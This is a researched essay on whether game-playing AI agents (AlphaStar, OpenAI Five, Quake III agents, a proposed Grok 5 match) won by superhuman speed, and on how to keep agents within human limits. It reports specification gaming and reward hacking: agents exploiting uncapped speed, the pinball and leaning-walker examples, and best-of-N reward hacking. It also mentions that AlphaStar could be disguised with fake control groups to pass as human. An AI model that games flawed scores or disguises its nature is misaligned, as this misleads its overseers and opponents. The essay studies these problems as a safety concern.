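In the *Nature* paper, Vinyals and colleagues compared seven versions of AlphaStar that differed only in their rate cap. Six had caps between 0% and 200% of the ladder version's cap, and the seventh had none. To save computation, they used a single map and a single match-up (Protoss against Protoss), left out the agents that normally search for weaknesses, and stopped training after 10 billion steps. At the reported training speed, that takes a little over two days, compared with 44 days for the final agents.

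DeepMind rated each version with 11,000 games against a fixed set of opponents. Some opponents followed particular strategies, such as an early rush or early flying units, and others were early agents from the full league. An agent that never acts has a rating of zero on this scale. The middle column below assumes that DeepMind simply scaled the ladder version's limit of 22 actions.

| Cap, relative to the ladder version | Non-duplicate actions per 5 seconds | Elo rating |
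|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | about 2 | 1,145 |
| 25% | 5–6 | 1,419 |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 |
| 100% | 22 | 1,540 |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 |
| No cap | unlimited | 1,392 |

In chess, a player whose rating is d points higher than the opponent's should score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The formula in the *Nature* paper uses e where the chess formula uses 10, so the same rating gap predicts fewer wins for the stronger agent. The agent with the standard cap would beat the one with no cap in 59% of games by the paper's formula and in 70% by the chess formula. Each rating is based on 11,000 games, so luck in individual games probably accounts for no more than about 20 points. Luck in training could account for more, because repeating the same training can produce an agent of different strength, and the figure shows only one rating for each cap.

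The agent scored four points lower with the cap halved to 132 actions per minute, a difference well within the margin of error. That rate is less than the 160 or so that the final AlphaStar averaged and only a little more than the pace of strong human players in DeepMind's replays. In this setting, AlphaStar did not need to act faster than people to reach its full strength.

Even the agent with a tenth of the allowance, about one new command every two seconds, had a rating of 1,145, compared with 603 for the game's built-in Elite opponent and 936 for an agent that had only imitated human players. The ratings come from games between programs and may not carry over to human opponents, but they suggest that AlphaStar learned a good deal through reinforcement learning that did not depend on speed.

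Other changes in the same set of experiments had much larger effects than doubling or halving the cap on the agent's action rate. Without any human data, the agent's rating fell from 1,540 to 149. When DeepMind added the weakness-seeking agents back into training, the rating rose from 1,540 to 1,824.

### Why looser caps made the agent weaker

Looser caps lowered the agent's rating, which Vinyals and colleagues had not expected. An agent allowed twice as many actions could have played as before and left the extra ones unused. They suggest that its training may have gone more into refining its micro and less into learning a variety of strategies. This is plausible because the agent trained against itself and its own older versions. Better control of a fight would have quickly won it more of those games, but would have helped less against the unfamiliar strategies in the test.

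There are other possible explanations. If every decision counts as a training step, a faster agent plays fewer games in the same number of steps. Ten billion steps cover ten million games at 1,000 actions per game, but only five million at 2,000. The faster agents also practised against equally fast opponents but were tested against opponents that presumably played under the standard cap, so some of what they had learned may no longer have applied.

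AlphaStar learned less well under a loose cap on its actions in a short training run. With 44 days of training, a faster agent might have mastered both micro and strategy and become stronger than a slower one, so the experiment doesn't show that extra actions are useless to an agent that already plays well.

A better way to measure how much of an agent's strength comes from speed is to take one trained agent and change only its cap. DeepMind did this only with the agent that had learned purely from human replays. It played against a copy of itself under various limits and did no worse under the ladder cap. However, this agent had never learned to win fights with bursts of rapid actions, so it had little use for the actions the cap removed. The same test on the final AlphaStar would have been far more informative.

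### What this leaves open about the December 2018 agents

The agents that beat TLO and MaNa could issue 50 commands in five seconds, close to the 44 of the 200% version. Their cap over a full minute was much tighter, at 300 actions compared with 528. This doesn't show that their speed was a handicap, because they saw the whole map and spent no actions on moving a camera, so each action was worth more.

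The opponents matter even more. In DeepMind's test, each agent played other programs, which, unlike MaNa, could answer fast micro with fast micro of their own. An agent that has neglected strategy in favour of micro may have a mediocre rating among programs and still beat a professional in every large battle. DeepMind's guess about loose caps fits rather well with the critics' complaint that AlphaStar had won the December matches through unit control.

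DeepMind has not published the obvious experiment, a rematch between MaNa and the same agents under the later, tighter cap.

### Slower agents in Quake III

DeepMind tested the value of speed more directly in a version of Quake III Arena called Capture the Flag. Two teams play in a maze or on an outdoor map, and each tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base. Players can "tag" opponents with a beam to send them back to their starting point. The team with the most captures after five minutes wins.

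*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes agents that learned this game from screen images and acted through a simulated gamepad. Forty people with experience of such games played with and against the agents. On average, teams of two humans captured 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two agents. The researchers also measured how humans and agents differed in handling the beam.

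| | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Time from an opponent's appearance to an attempted tag | 258 ms | 559 ms |
| Time from an opponent's appearance to a successful tag | 233 ms | 627 ms |
| Share of attempts that succeeded | 80% | 48% |
| Share of tags made at long range | 0.5% | 17% |

The agents were quicker and more accurate at close range, while people were better at a distance, probably because people saw a sharper picture and could aim more finely. Jaderberg and colleagues tested how much the agents' advantages mattered by making the agents worse at tagging, without retraining them. The game randomly discarded some of the agents' tags, which made them less accurate and also slower to tag successfully, since they had to try again. An agent made 15 decisions a second, so if it retried at every decision, losing half of its tags would delay a successful tag by 67 ms on average.

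As accuracy fell from 80% to 40%, which is below the human level, the agents' chance of beating a team of scripted bots fell from 100% to 90%. Slower tagging did not affect their chance of winning until the average time to a successful tag exceeded 375 ms. At 448 ms, they won 85% of games.

These results show that the agents did not depend entirely on fast, accurate shooting, but they do not show how the agents would have done at human speed. People took 627 ms to land a tag, and the slowest agents in the test closed only a little over half of the gap between the unimpaired agents' time and the human time. Discarding more than 90% of the tags did not slow them further. The agents could also still turn, dodge and run at full speed. Their opponents were medium-skill bots that the unimpaired agents always beat, so a moderate loss of strength might not have shown up in the results. On the other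 hand, an agent that trains with an impairment can learn to work around it, so the researchers regard their figures as a lower bound on what impaired agents could achieve.

A year later, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) reported in *Capture the Flag* on agents trained with a built-in delay of 267 ms. If the delay added to the earlier response time, these agents would have attempted a tag after about 525 ms, close to the 559 ms humans took. Strong human players won 21% of their games against these agents, and intermediate players won 12%. The agents made about as many tags as the humans but captured, picked up and recovered flags more often.

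This is the best evidence from any of these games that an agent could beat people without faster reactions, though the delay seems to have weakened the agents somewhat. In the 2018 tournament, no pair of humans beat a pair of agents, although a human paired with an agent occasionally did. Professional game testers, who looked for weaknesses over many hours, won 30% of games against the delayed agents, only slightly more than the 25% in the earlier study.

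The testers had also learned to beat the undelayed agents consistently on one fixed map, despite the agents' faster reactions. They studied the agents' preferred routes, drew maps and coordinated their attacks to avoid those routes. They could not repeat this when the map changed every game.

### Is fast play just fast thinking?

The reader of Korzekwa's analysis who argued that players are held back by working out where to click is a former semi-professional who regularly reached Grandmaster rank. This player thinks the whole dispute over action rates is misguided, for the following reasons:

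1. Being good at StarCraft means working out which actions are needed, and doing so quickly. A beginner may need seconds to find a move that a professional sees almost at once.
2. People's hands can move faster than they do in a real fight, as MaNa showed when he switched rapidly between his workers and his main building.
3. What holds players back in a fight is therefore the time they need to decide, not the time they need to click.
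4. An agent that acts faster in a fight is better at the skill that separates professionals from amateurs, so a cap on its actions handicaps the very thing that the match is supposed to compare.

The player compares this to speed chess against AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. A human would lose because AlphaZero finds good moves faster, not because the human's hands are too slow. On this view, researchers who want to test slow, deliberate planning should pick a different game.

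Korzekwa's combat figures partly support the argument. Professionals acted much faster outside combat than in it, so their fingers were not at their limit in combat. But tapping two keys in turn is much easier than clicking on one wounded soldier in a moving crowd, and aiming takes time even when a player knows where to click. The drop could come from slower decisions, slower aiming or both. Another commenter pointed out that every click in a battle is also a decision, which makes it very hard to measure physical speed separately.

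Researchers could still separate the limits of thinking and aiming in an experiment. A program could highlight the unit that needs to retreat and the spot where it should go, so that the player only has to click. Thinking would be the main limit if professionals then reached AlphaStar's combat rate of nearly 500 APM, and aiming would be if they stayed at their usual combat rate. The player's claim that people can click on predetermined spots fast enough implies the first outcome, but no results from such an experiment seem to exist.

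Even if thinking is the main limit on play, a cap on an agent's action rate need not handicap its thinking much. The cap restricts how many commands the agent gives, not how quickly it can assess a battle and choose the most valuable ones. Halving AlphaStar's cap barely changed its rating, which is hard to explain if skill at StarCraft is mostly acting quickly. The agent became clearly weaker only at a quarter of the original cap, or about one new command per second.

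The argument also treats all thinking in StarCraft as one skill. AlphaStar was extremely quick at decisions it had practised in millions of games, such as which unit to pull back, and sometimes very poor at others. In one ladder game, a half-trained version trapped its own units behind its factories. It could have lifted the buildings, but it destroyed one and immediately started to rebuild it. A human wouldn't need to think quickly to avoid that mistake. The former semi-professional acknowledges that people work out new strategies between games and refine them in practice, without time pressure.

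OpenAI Five won with an average reaction time of 217 ms, much closer to a human's, which is evidence against the idea that agents win only by reacting before people can. Its wins do not rule out an advantage in thinking speed, because the agent, unlike a person, needed no extra time for hard decisions. The Quake III measurements suggest that people respond far more slowly in a game than in a laboratory, although their 559 ms response time included time to turn and aim.

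Slowing the game down for both sides would be a better test. At half speed, human players would have twice as long to think about each situation, and developers could double the agent's delay to keep its reactions the same in game time. If people then started to win, the agent's advantage would have been mostly fast thinking, but if they kept losing, it would have been better judgement or information.

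### Where each agent's advantage lay

The evidence suggests that the December 2018 version of AlphaStar had an advantage in fast, exact unit control and in its view of the whole map. These advantages were most useful in large battles, which is where it beat MaNa. It must also have managed its economy and production well, since much faster bots had lost badly to professionals. Nobody knows how many of the ten games it would have won under the later limits.

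Speed explains much less of the ladder version's success. That version won 61 of its last 90 rated games. Vinyals and colleagues published its effective actions per minute (EPM) alongside those of human players.

| Race | AlphaStar, average EPM | Humans, average EPM | AlphaStar, 99.9th percentile | Humans, 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 183 | 174 | 487 | 671 |
| Protoss | 187 | 165 | 503 | 739 |
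| Zerg | 211 | 205 | 655 | 1,259 |

AlphaStar averaged 3% to 13% more effective actions per minute (EPM) than the humans, although its APM was lower, because it wasted fewer actions. Its peak EPM was 27% to 48% lower than theirs. Its highest reading as Zerg was 823 EPM, the figure Han and colleagues quoted. A lead of a few percent in useful commands is unlikely to put a player above 99.8% of the ladder. The agent's precise unit selection may have helped more, but DeepMind did not test an agent without it.

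The evidence suggests that OpenAI Five's strength did not come from its action rate, since it used only about a third of the actions it could have taken. It probably had some advantage in reaction time, and it certainly had an advantage in information because it had a wider view of the game than people do. Berner and colleagues do not believe that this wider view significantly biased the comparison with people, but they could have checked by training an agent with a restricted view.

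The agent's record against the public doesn't help to separate these causes. Its opponents abandoned 3,140 of the 7,215 games that OpenAI counted as wins, some of them before play had started. Without those games, its win rate would still be 99.0%, which is too high to show whether a slower or less well-informed agent would have done noticeably worse.

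## What counts as matching a human

DeepMind and its critics could agree on how many commands AlphaStar had issued and still disagree about whether it had played at human speed, because they compared it with different things. In the *Nature* paper, DeepMind compared its peaks with the highest rates people reach at any point in a game. Korzekwa compared them with the rates professionals reach in combat. People in the dispute used at least four standards, mostly without stating them. By these standards, an agent matches a human if:

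- a person could physically do the same thing at least once
- top players usually do it
- it is no faster than the slowest professional who still wins
- an observer cannot tell its play from a person's

### Four standards applied to one burst

The December 2018 caps allowed AlphaStar 50 commands in five seconds. They would have let it use all 50 in one battle to pull 25 wounded soldiers out of the firing line and send each back in, without ever picking the wrong soldier.

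A person could match the burst's 50 commands in five seconds if only the number of commands counted, since professionals often reach 46 to 50 actions in that time outside combat. But a human normally needs two aimed clicks for each of these commands, one on the soldier and one on the destination. That makes 100 aimed clicks in five seconds, or one every 50 ms. The quick mouse user in the Fitts's law example needs 100 ms even for a target already under the pointer, so a person could not match the burst once accuracy counts.

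The "at least once" test is also generous for slower bursts that a human hand could manage. If a hurried player picks the right unit 90% of the time, they will get 50 right in a row about once in 200 attempts, so an agent that did this in every battle would still pass.

The burst fails if the standard is what top players usually do, since their typical combat peaks in Korzekwa's sample were 17 to 29 actions in five seconds. It fails by a wider margin if the standard is the lowest combat peak of a professional who won, which was 18 actions. It's hard to argue that an agent needed superhuman speed to win if it stayed below a speed at which people win. But the 18-action figure comes from a single player, whose game may have included no large battle.

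Whether an observer would notice the burst depends on what the observer can see. The opponent is busy fighting and sees units moving, not commands. Viewers of the January broadcast could see an APM counter, and some objected to what it showed. Someone with the replay can list every command and see that none is redundant.

| Standard | Comparison for five seconds of play | Burst of 50 exact commands |
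|---|---|---|
| Possible once, counting commands only | 46–50 actions, outside combat | Passes |
| Possible once, counting accuracy as well | About 10–19 aimed clicks, by Fitts's law | Fails |
| Usual for top players | 17–29 actions in combat | Fails |
| Enough for a professional to win | 18 actions in combat | Fails |
| Opponent can't tell | Movement of units on the screen | May pass |
| Replay analyst can't tell | Full list of commands | Fails |

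If each command counts as one action, the ladder version's later cap of 22 commands is within the usual range for professionals and slightly above the lowest winning peak. But the game can count one agent command as up to three actions, and 66 actions would be far above both. Whether the cap matches a human therefore depends as much on how one counts actions as on which standard one picks.

### Exact copies and deliberate handicaps

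Many players thought that AlphaStar's limits should match a human's in every respect: rate of useful actions, reaction time, camera control and clicking accuracy. The best reason is that an agent trained to win will exploit whatever its developers forget to limit. DeepMind's first caps kept the average action rate moderate, but the agent used bursts of rapid actions in battles. DeepMind then restricted its view with a camera, but the agent could still select any set of its units without a mouse.

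Researchers who build football-playing robots have faced the same problem. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) describes how Peter Stone and his co-authors looked for rules that would preserve "the essence of the game" in a match between robots and people. Robots should not run much faster than a person, and they should communicate only through sounds that humans can hear. If the robots then won, most people would agree that they had beaten humans at football rather than at a similar-looking game.

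Human limits are hard to copy exactly because they depend on one another and on the situation. People aim worse when they hurry and react more slowly when something surprises them. A developer would have to measure all this and then decide which players to copy. Even with delays in the human range, the agents in the Lunar Lander study corrected a tilt in less than half the time people took.

A simpler proposal is to make the agent act and react somewhat more slowly than a human. Nobody knows the exact human limits, but a moderate error in estimating them wouldn't matter, because if an agent is clearly slower than its opponent and still wins, critics can't attribute the win to speed. Some supporters of this proposal think the talk of fairness is misguided. They see the limits as an experimental control that rules out speed as an explanation of the result.

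DeepMind's experiment suggests that such a handicap has little effect on playing strength. AlphaStar's rating barely changed when DeepMind halved the cap. At a quarter of the cap, the agent could issue five or six new commands in five seconds. Even if the game counted each command three times, the total would be at most 18 actions, the same as a professional's lowest peak in a win. The agent was weaker at that cap but still much stronger than one that had only imitated people, though nobody knows how it would have done against MaNa.

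An agent with a low cap on actions can still have other advantages over a person. Five exact commands, chosen with full knowledge of every visible unit's health, may be worth more than twenty hurried clicks. Nobody has worked out how much speed a given gain in accuracy is worth, so a developer who wants an undisputed win has to keep the agent below human level in both speed and accuracy.

### Limits that serve the game

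Other people cared less about resemblance to humans than about limits that push an agent towards varied strategies that are rewarding to watch and study. One suggestion was to replace all of AlphaStar's limits with a single delay of 400 to 500 ms, which is longer than a person's reaction time. Very fast, exact commands would lose much of their value if they always arrived that late, so the agent would have to plan further ahead. Developers would also have only one number to set, and they wouldn't need to base it on human play.

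A delay alone would probably not achieve this. Suppose five enemies fire at one soldier once a second, and ten hits kill it. The first volley takes half its health. An agent with a 450 ms delay can still pull the soldier back more than half a second before the second volley, and can do the same for twenty others at once. If ten enemies fire together, the soldier dies in one volley and no reaction could save it. The delay matters only between these extremes, when the damage is spread over less than half a second.

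Another objection is to the aim of matching a human. Players found many of StarCraft's interesting strategies by abusing whatever the rules allowed, and the designers then repaired the balance. An agent barred from looking for its own tricks has different incentives from the players who shaped the game. Canaan and colleagues cite a writer named Huang, who thinks it was good that AlphaStar found a strategy that used its advantages so fully, because DeepMind wants its methods to help with complex real-world problems. That is a reasonable case for having no limits, but a developer who accepts it can't also present its agent's wins as evidence of better judgement.

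### The argument that no comparison is fair

Canaan and colleagues, who research games and AI, argue that a completely fair contest between a person and a program is impossible. They list seven ways one side may have an advantage. Some examples below are theirs, and others come from the matches described earlier.

| Dimension | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Do both sides receive the same information? | OpenAI Five read the health of every visible unit, while a person clicks on units one by one |
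| Output | Do both have the same ways of acting? | OpenAI Five named an ability and a target and had no mouse to move |
| Experience | Have both practised equally? | OpenAI Five had played about 45,000 years' worth of Dota |
| Knowledge | Do both have the same prepared material? | IBM's chess computer Deep Blue used a database of openings and endgames |
| Compute | Do both have the same computing power? | DeepMind trained each AlphaStar agent on 32 specialised chips for 44 days |
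| Psychology | Do emotions and fatigue affect both? | Garry Kasparov, who lost to Deep Blue, pointed out that he felt fear and needed rest |
| Common sense | Do both know the same things about the world? | People expect a cracked wall to break when they bomb it |

Their first reason is that people disagree about which advantages should count. Weightlifting is meant to test physical strength, which should not affect the result of a chess game. Contests between humans usually have rules about bodies and equipment, such as weight classes and bans on certain drugs, and treat nearly everything else as skill. Spectators praise a person for calculating further ahead or staying calm, but may call the same advantage unfair in a machine.

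Attempts to remove the advantages also lead to absurd results. A developer could imitate fear by adding random errors to a program's judgement at tense moments, but this would defeat the purpose of building a strong player. Organisers could instead give the human the machine's aids, such as opening tables and spare boards for trying out moves. With enough aids, though, the human would just be relaying moves from the same program they are playing against. Banning the program's techniques doesn't work either, because a critic can describe any technique as mere calculation, and then no program could show mastery of a game.

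A program and a person can get different information from the same screen. The human eye sees sharply only near the centre of its gaze, and a program that reads pixels can judge more exactly than a person whether an enemy is within range of a spell. But a person can guess at once that they should collect a coin, attack a spider and avoid a fire. Canaan and colleagues conclude that only an artificial system "essentially equivalent to a flesh and blood human" could compete on completely fair terms.

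Canaan and colleagues are probably right about complete fairness, but they are arguing against the claim that winning a game demonstrates human-level intelligence. Whether AlphaStar won its battles through speed is a narrower question, and researchers can answer it by changing AlphaStar's speed and leaving the other six differences alone. Canaan and colleagues don't dismiss unfair matches. They observe that after a program reaches a milestone, researchers often reduce its reliance on advantages such as extremely fast reactions. DeepMind did something similar with AlphaStar later in 2019.

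### A professional's approval

In the *Nature* paper, Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that there is no universally accepted notion of fairness for real-time matches between people and computers. They relied instead on advice from professional players and Blizzard, and they printed an approving statement by TLO. He said the agent felt very different from the January version, better than people in some respects and worse in others, and fair overall.

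TLO could compare the two versions, but he was also an adviser to the project and a co-author of the paper. More seriously, DeepMind had also consulted him about the January caps, which turned out to be much looser than they looked. His advice did not prevent that mistake, so his approval of the later limits is weak evidence that DeepMind fully corrected it, and the measured action rates are better evidence.

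He judged that the agent's control was not beyond what a human could theoretically achieve. This is the most lenient of the four standards, and an agent could meet it while controlling its army better in every battle than any professional does.

A player's impressions of an opponent can also be wrong. TLO faced a different agent in each of his five games, but a commenter on Korzekwa's analysis recalled that he had thought they were all the same one. After losing to OpenAI Five, OG's captain Johan "N0tail" Sundstein was uncomfortable with a machine "being able to out-reflex you over and over", according to Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025). OpenAI Five's average reaction time was only slightly shorter than the laboratory figure for humans, so a measured delay close to a human's may not feel human to an opponent.

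Expert judgments could be more informative if developers asked several experts from outside the project and did not tell them which version of the agent they were facing. If professionals could not tell an agent with the standard cap from one with half that cap, their approval of either would be weak evidence that its limits match a human's.

### Anonymous games on the ladder

DeepMind's other check was to have AlphaStar play under anonymous accounts on Blizzard's European ladder. Blizzard invited players to opt in, and the matchmaking system chose the opponents. Three versions played 360 games: 90 by the agent trained only on human replays, 180 by a half-trained agent and 90 by the final one. AlphaStar did not know its opponents' identities either. Vinyals and colleagues wanted to measure its strength under steady conditions, and they note that these games don't show how well it would do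 against someone who played it repeatedly.

Anonymity prevented opponents from preparing special tactics, but the games did not test whether AlphaStar played like a human. DeepMind published no survey asking opponents whether they thought they had played a machine. The only evidence comes from people who became suspicious, looked at replays and noticed that the accounts used no control groups, which opponents cannot see during a game. It's also unclear how often players wrongly suspected a human of being a machine.

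This clue has little to do with strength, since AlphaStar didn't need control groups. Its real advantages could be much harder to spot. For instance, it received the exact time until each visible enemy could fire again. This information can decide fights, but an observer could miss it because a replay doesn't show what a player knew.

Disguise can also help an AI meet the observer standard. A programmer could make AlphaStar assign useless control groups and click five times on every destination. This would make its play look more human without changing its strength.

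No proper test seems to exist. In one, experts would try to identify AlphaStar's games in a mixed set of replays with the control-group data removed. If there were 40 replays and half were AlphaStar's, someone who guessed would get 27 or more right only about 2% of the time. An expert who did that well would almost certainly have noticed a real difference, and could then explain what it was.

### Grok 5 and League of Legends

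On 25 November 2025, Elon Musk proposed that Grok 5, a planned model from his company xAI, play the best human League of Legends team in 2026. *TLoL*, a blog about building AI for that game, quotes his two main conditions. Grok must watch the monitor through a camera and see "no more" than a person with 20/20 vision could, and its reaction latency and click rate must be "no faster than human".

The camera rule removes the largest information advantage that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five had. Grok would have to estimate health from a bar and find characters in a crowded picture, instead of receiving a list. If the monitor shows the ordinary game, Grok would also have to move its view around the map. The blog presumes this, but Musk didn't mention it in his conditions.

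The 20/20 vision limit restricts Grok less than it seems to. A person with 20/20 vision can distinguish details about a sixtieth of a degree across, or 0.17 mm at 60 cm. A pixel on an ordinary 24-inch monitor is about 0.28 mm wide, so the person can already make out single pixels. But people see this sharply only in about the central two degrees of their vision, which at 60 cm is a circle 2 cm wide, or about 0.2% of the screen. A camera that is equally sharp everywhere would let Grok read the whole screen at once, including the small map in the corner. Whether Grok would then see "no more" than a person depends on whether the person gets a single glance or a minute to look around.

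The speed rule doesn't specify which human. Sheep Esports took it to mean average human capabilities, while International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* describes the limit as the speed of a professional player. The rule also doesn't say over what period to measure the click rate, and the choice of period is what allowed AlphaStar's bursts of actions. The latency could be the 250 ms of a laboratory test or the much longer time people need in a real game. In Quake III, people took 559 ms to attempt a tag, so a machine with a delay of 250 ms could satisfy the rule and still respond more than twice as fast as they did.

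Neither condition limits accuracy, which matters in League of Legends because players can sidestep many attacks. Musk also raised the idea of robots playing with a mouse and keyboard, according to Supercar Blondie's *Grok 5 is set to play League of Legends in an attempt*. A robot hand would at least need time to move, though it could still be steadier than a human's.

A League of Legends team has five players, and Musk also did not specify whether five copies of Grok could share what they see. Canaan and colleagues quote a critic who compared OpenAI Five to a team with "programmable mice and telepathy". Tournaments have disqualified human players for using programmable mice.

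VnExpress' *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok* reports that Musk also claimed Grok 5 would be able to play any game by reading the instructions and experimenting. This is relevant to whether the AI and its human opponents have equal experience and knowledge, which DeepMind and OpenAI never tried to ensure. But without a limit on experimenting, Grok could still practise for far longer than any human could in a career.

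The main obstacle for a large language model may have been its own slowness rather than the speed rule. In the same week as Musk's post, a developer had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 play League of Legends by clicking and typing on a computer. *TLoL* quotes his report that the model managed this fairly well but didn't win, because it responded too slowly.

Sheep Esports reported that the reigning world champions, T1, accepted the challenge and that a co-founder of Riot Games, which makes League of Legends, replied "Let's Discuss". T1's star Faker said in December 2025 that he believed his team could win. Nobody had confirmed a date by April 2026, according to International Business Times.

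No outlet seems to have reported that the match took place. On 10 November 2026, xAI was still training Grok 4.8, the model before Grok 5, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) ("How strong can Grok 5 really be?") reports that Musk suggested the same day that Grok 5 might need another two or three months. xAI had still not released Grok 5 in early December, so a match within 2026 is very unlikely.

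## What the episode shows about keeping machine actions within human limits

Gaps like those in AlphaStar's limits are likely to appear whenever developers limit a machine one quantity at a time. The argument runs as follows:

1. People can act very fast or very accurately, but not both at once.
2. If developers cap speed and accuracy separately, each at the human maximum, an agent may combine top speed with top accuracy, which no person does.
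3. An agent trained to win will find such combinations if they help it win.
4. Separate caps therefore don't keep an agent within the human range, even if it never breaks any of them.

The gap can be large. Suppose the best human players hit the right unit less often as they speed up in a crowded fight.

| Aimed commands per second | Share that reach the right unit | Correct commands per second |
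|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 90% | 3.6 |
| 6 | 70% | 4.2 |
| 10 | 30% | 3.0 |

People give the most correct commands, 4.2 per second, when they give six commands per second in total. A developer notices that the fastest players give ten commands per second and that the most careful players get 98% of their commands right, and caps the agent's speed and accuracy at those two values. The agent can then give 9.8 correct commands per second, more than twice the human best, while staying within both caps.

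The developer could lower the caps to four commands per second and 90% accuracy, so that the agent's best combination of speed and accuracy is one that people also achieve. But the agent could then no longer work slowly at 98% accuracy or hurry at six commands per second, although people can do either. A joint limit avoids this problem by making the permitted accuracy depend on the current rate, but the developer then has to measure human accuracy at each rate.

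The gap between what separate caps allow and what humans can do grows as developers cap more quantities. Suppose, in another invented example, that people divide a fixed amount of attention among several abilities, each scored on a scale where 1 is the human maximum, and that the scores can't total more than 1. With two abilities, humans can reach half of the combinations that separate caps allow. With three, they can reach a sixth, and with five, only 1/120.

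### Where the argument can fail

There is good evidence that people trade accuracy for speed. Fitts's law describes this trade-off for aiming, and Korzekwa observes that when professionals exceed 600 APM, even their useful commands tend not to need very accurate clicks or quick movement across the map. But not all abilities limit each other. A person can shout while sprinting, so the separate rules proposed for a football robot's speed and signals probably work well enough.

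Separate caps also work if the quantities are physically linked. A robot hand that has to push a mouse would probably become less accurate as it sped up, even if no rule required it.

Simmons and colleagues tried to give their simulated Lunar Lander partners human limits. Besides the delays, the partners had to hold each press for at least 80 ms. A single random number set how well each partner judged both speed and angle, so no partner judged one well and the other poorly. The partners still corrected tilts much faster than people did, so imposing several human limits together does not guarantee that software will perform like a person.

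The least certain step is that the agent will find the combinations that earn high reward. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives several examples of agents finding such tricks. One agent playing a pinball game trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce and score indefinitely. Another was supposed to learn to walk but was rewarded for leaning forward, so it leaned until it fell over.

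AlphaStar's bursts look like another case. Korzekwa thinks the agent seemed to save much of its action budget for destroying enemy forces. The caps did not let it save actions for more than a minute, so it may simply have played calmly between fights. Under either explanation, it used its speed in fights, where acting fast won games.

OpenAI Five never learned to use its option to delay actions, and the final AlphaStar seems to have made little use of its extra interface powers. An agent may not discover a trick during training, or the trick may not be worth using. Developers can't rely on an agent continuing to ignore a trick, since longer training or different opponents could lead it to start using it.

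### Choosing among human actions

Developers can keep an agent's behavior close to recorded human play instead of listing every quantity that needs a cap. Human replays already reflect trade-offs such as the one between speed and accuracy. They will contain almost no bursts of fifty exact commands, even if nobody has ever measured how accuracy falls with speed.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method of this kind called quantilization. A quantilizer ranks the actions a person might take by their expected results, then picks one at random from the top fraction q (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). An ordinary maximizer would take the best action, however strange.

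Let D(a) be the probability that a person takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The actions in the best fraction have a total probability of q under D. To choose among them in proportion to how often people take them, the quantilizer divides each probability by q. It never takes the others, and an action on the borderline gets only part of its share. For every action, therefore,

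Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a causes, which is never less than zero. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is a person's expected harm. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times the person's, and with q = 0.01 it is at most 100 times. The proof doesn't require anyone to know which actions are harmful.

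Suppose a developer has 1,000 recorded human responses to an ambush, and one of them leads to disaster for reasons the scoring misses. An agent that copies a random response picks the bad one once in 1,000 times. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the 100 responses with the best scores, so if the bad one is among them, it comes up once in 100 times. A maximizer picks the bad response every time if it has the highest score.

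Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same limit on each action achieves a better expected score. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* points out that a common alternative, taking the action with the highest sum of score and human-likeness, has no such guarantee. An agent that does this still tends to settle on one action, and nothing limits the harm if that action has a hidden fault.

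### What the bound leaves out

The bound is relative, so ten times the human level of harm is acceptable only if the human level is very low. *Embedded Agency* (2019) also warns that developers will be tempted to adjust the setting. Each time they make the agent more selective, its performance seems to improve while the risk grows, until the agent fails, possibly without warning.

Carey shows that the guarantee can fail when actions have hidden benefits as well as hidden harms. The hidden harms and benefits of people's actions may balance out, but a quantilizer may discard the low-scoring actions that brought the benefits and keep the harmful ones. If the hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only pure imitation is guaranteed to do about as well as people.

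MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, partly because the factor 1/q multiplies with each action. If an agent quantilizes each of the 1,000 or so actions in a StarCraft game separately, even the mild setting q = 0.9 allows it to make some sequences of actions (1/0.9)^1000 times as likely as a person would. That number has 46 digits, which is far too large to be a useful bound.

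The agent could instead quantilize over whole games, ranking complete ways of playing. The factor 1/q then applies only once, but it also limits how much better than people the agent can become. If humanlike play beats a professional in one game out of 100, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could win nearly every time. If humanlike play wins only once in a million games, the same quantilizer can win at most once in 10,000.

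Carey tested quantilizers on the pinball game, the walking task and a third task in which a car must climb out of a valley, using between 380 and 3,835 human attempts at each. The quantilizers learned by imitating only the attempts that scored highest on a flawed measure. They did better on the true goal than agents that maximized that measure. But a quantilizer did much better than plain imitation only in the walking task, at the strictest setting, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. These results support quantilization as a protection against flawed measures but offer little evidence that it produces skill beyond the human level.

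Developers now often use a similar method called best-of-N, in which a model proposes N actions and a scoring program picks one. An action's probability of being picked is at most N × D(a), where D is now the model's own distribution, because the model must first propose it. N therefore plays the same role as 1/q. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a threshold beyond which stronger selection makes the true result worse, because the scoring program increasingly picks actions it has overrated.

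*Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines the same problem in models that control robots. Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of tasks safely. Choosing among 75 proposals raised this by eight or nine percentage points when the choice favoured high scores but didn't always take the highest. Most of the gain disappeared when the preference for high scores was very weak. No setting was best for both completing tasks and avoiding safety violations under every kind of scoring error.

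### How small deviations add up

AlphaStar's human prior was a softer restriction. Vinyals and colleagues based its penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the agent's choices and those of the imitator trained on human replays. If π(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a and h(a) the probability that the imitator does, one form of the divergence is

KL(π‖h) = Σ π(a) × log(π(a) / h(a))

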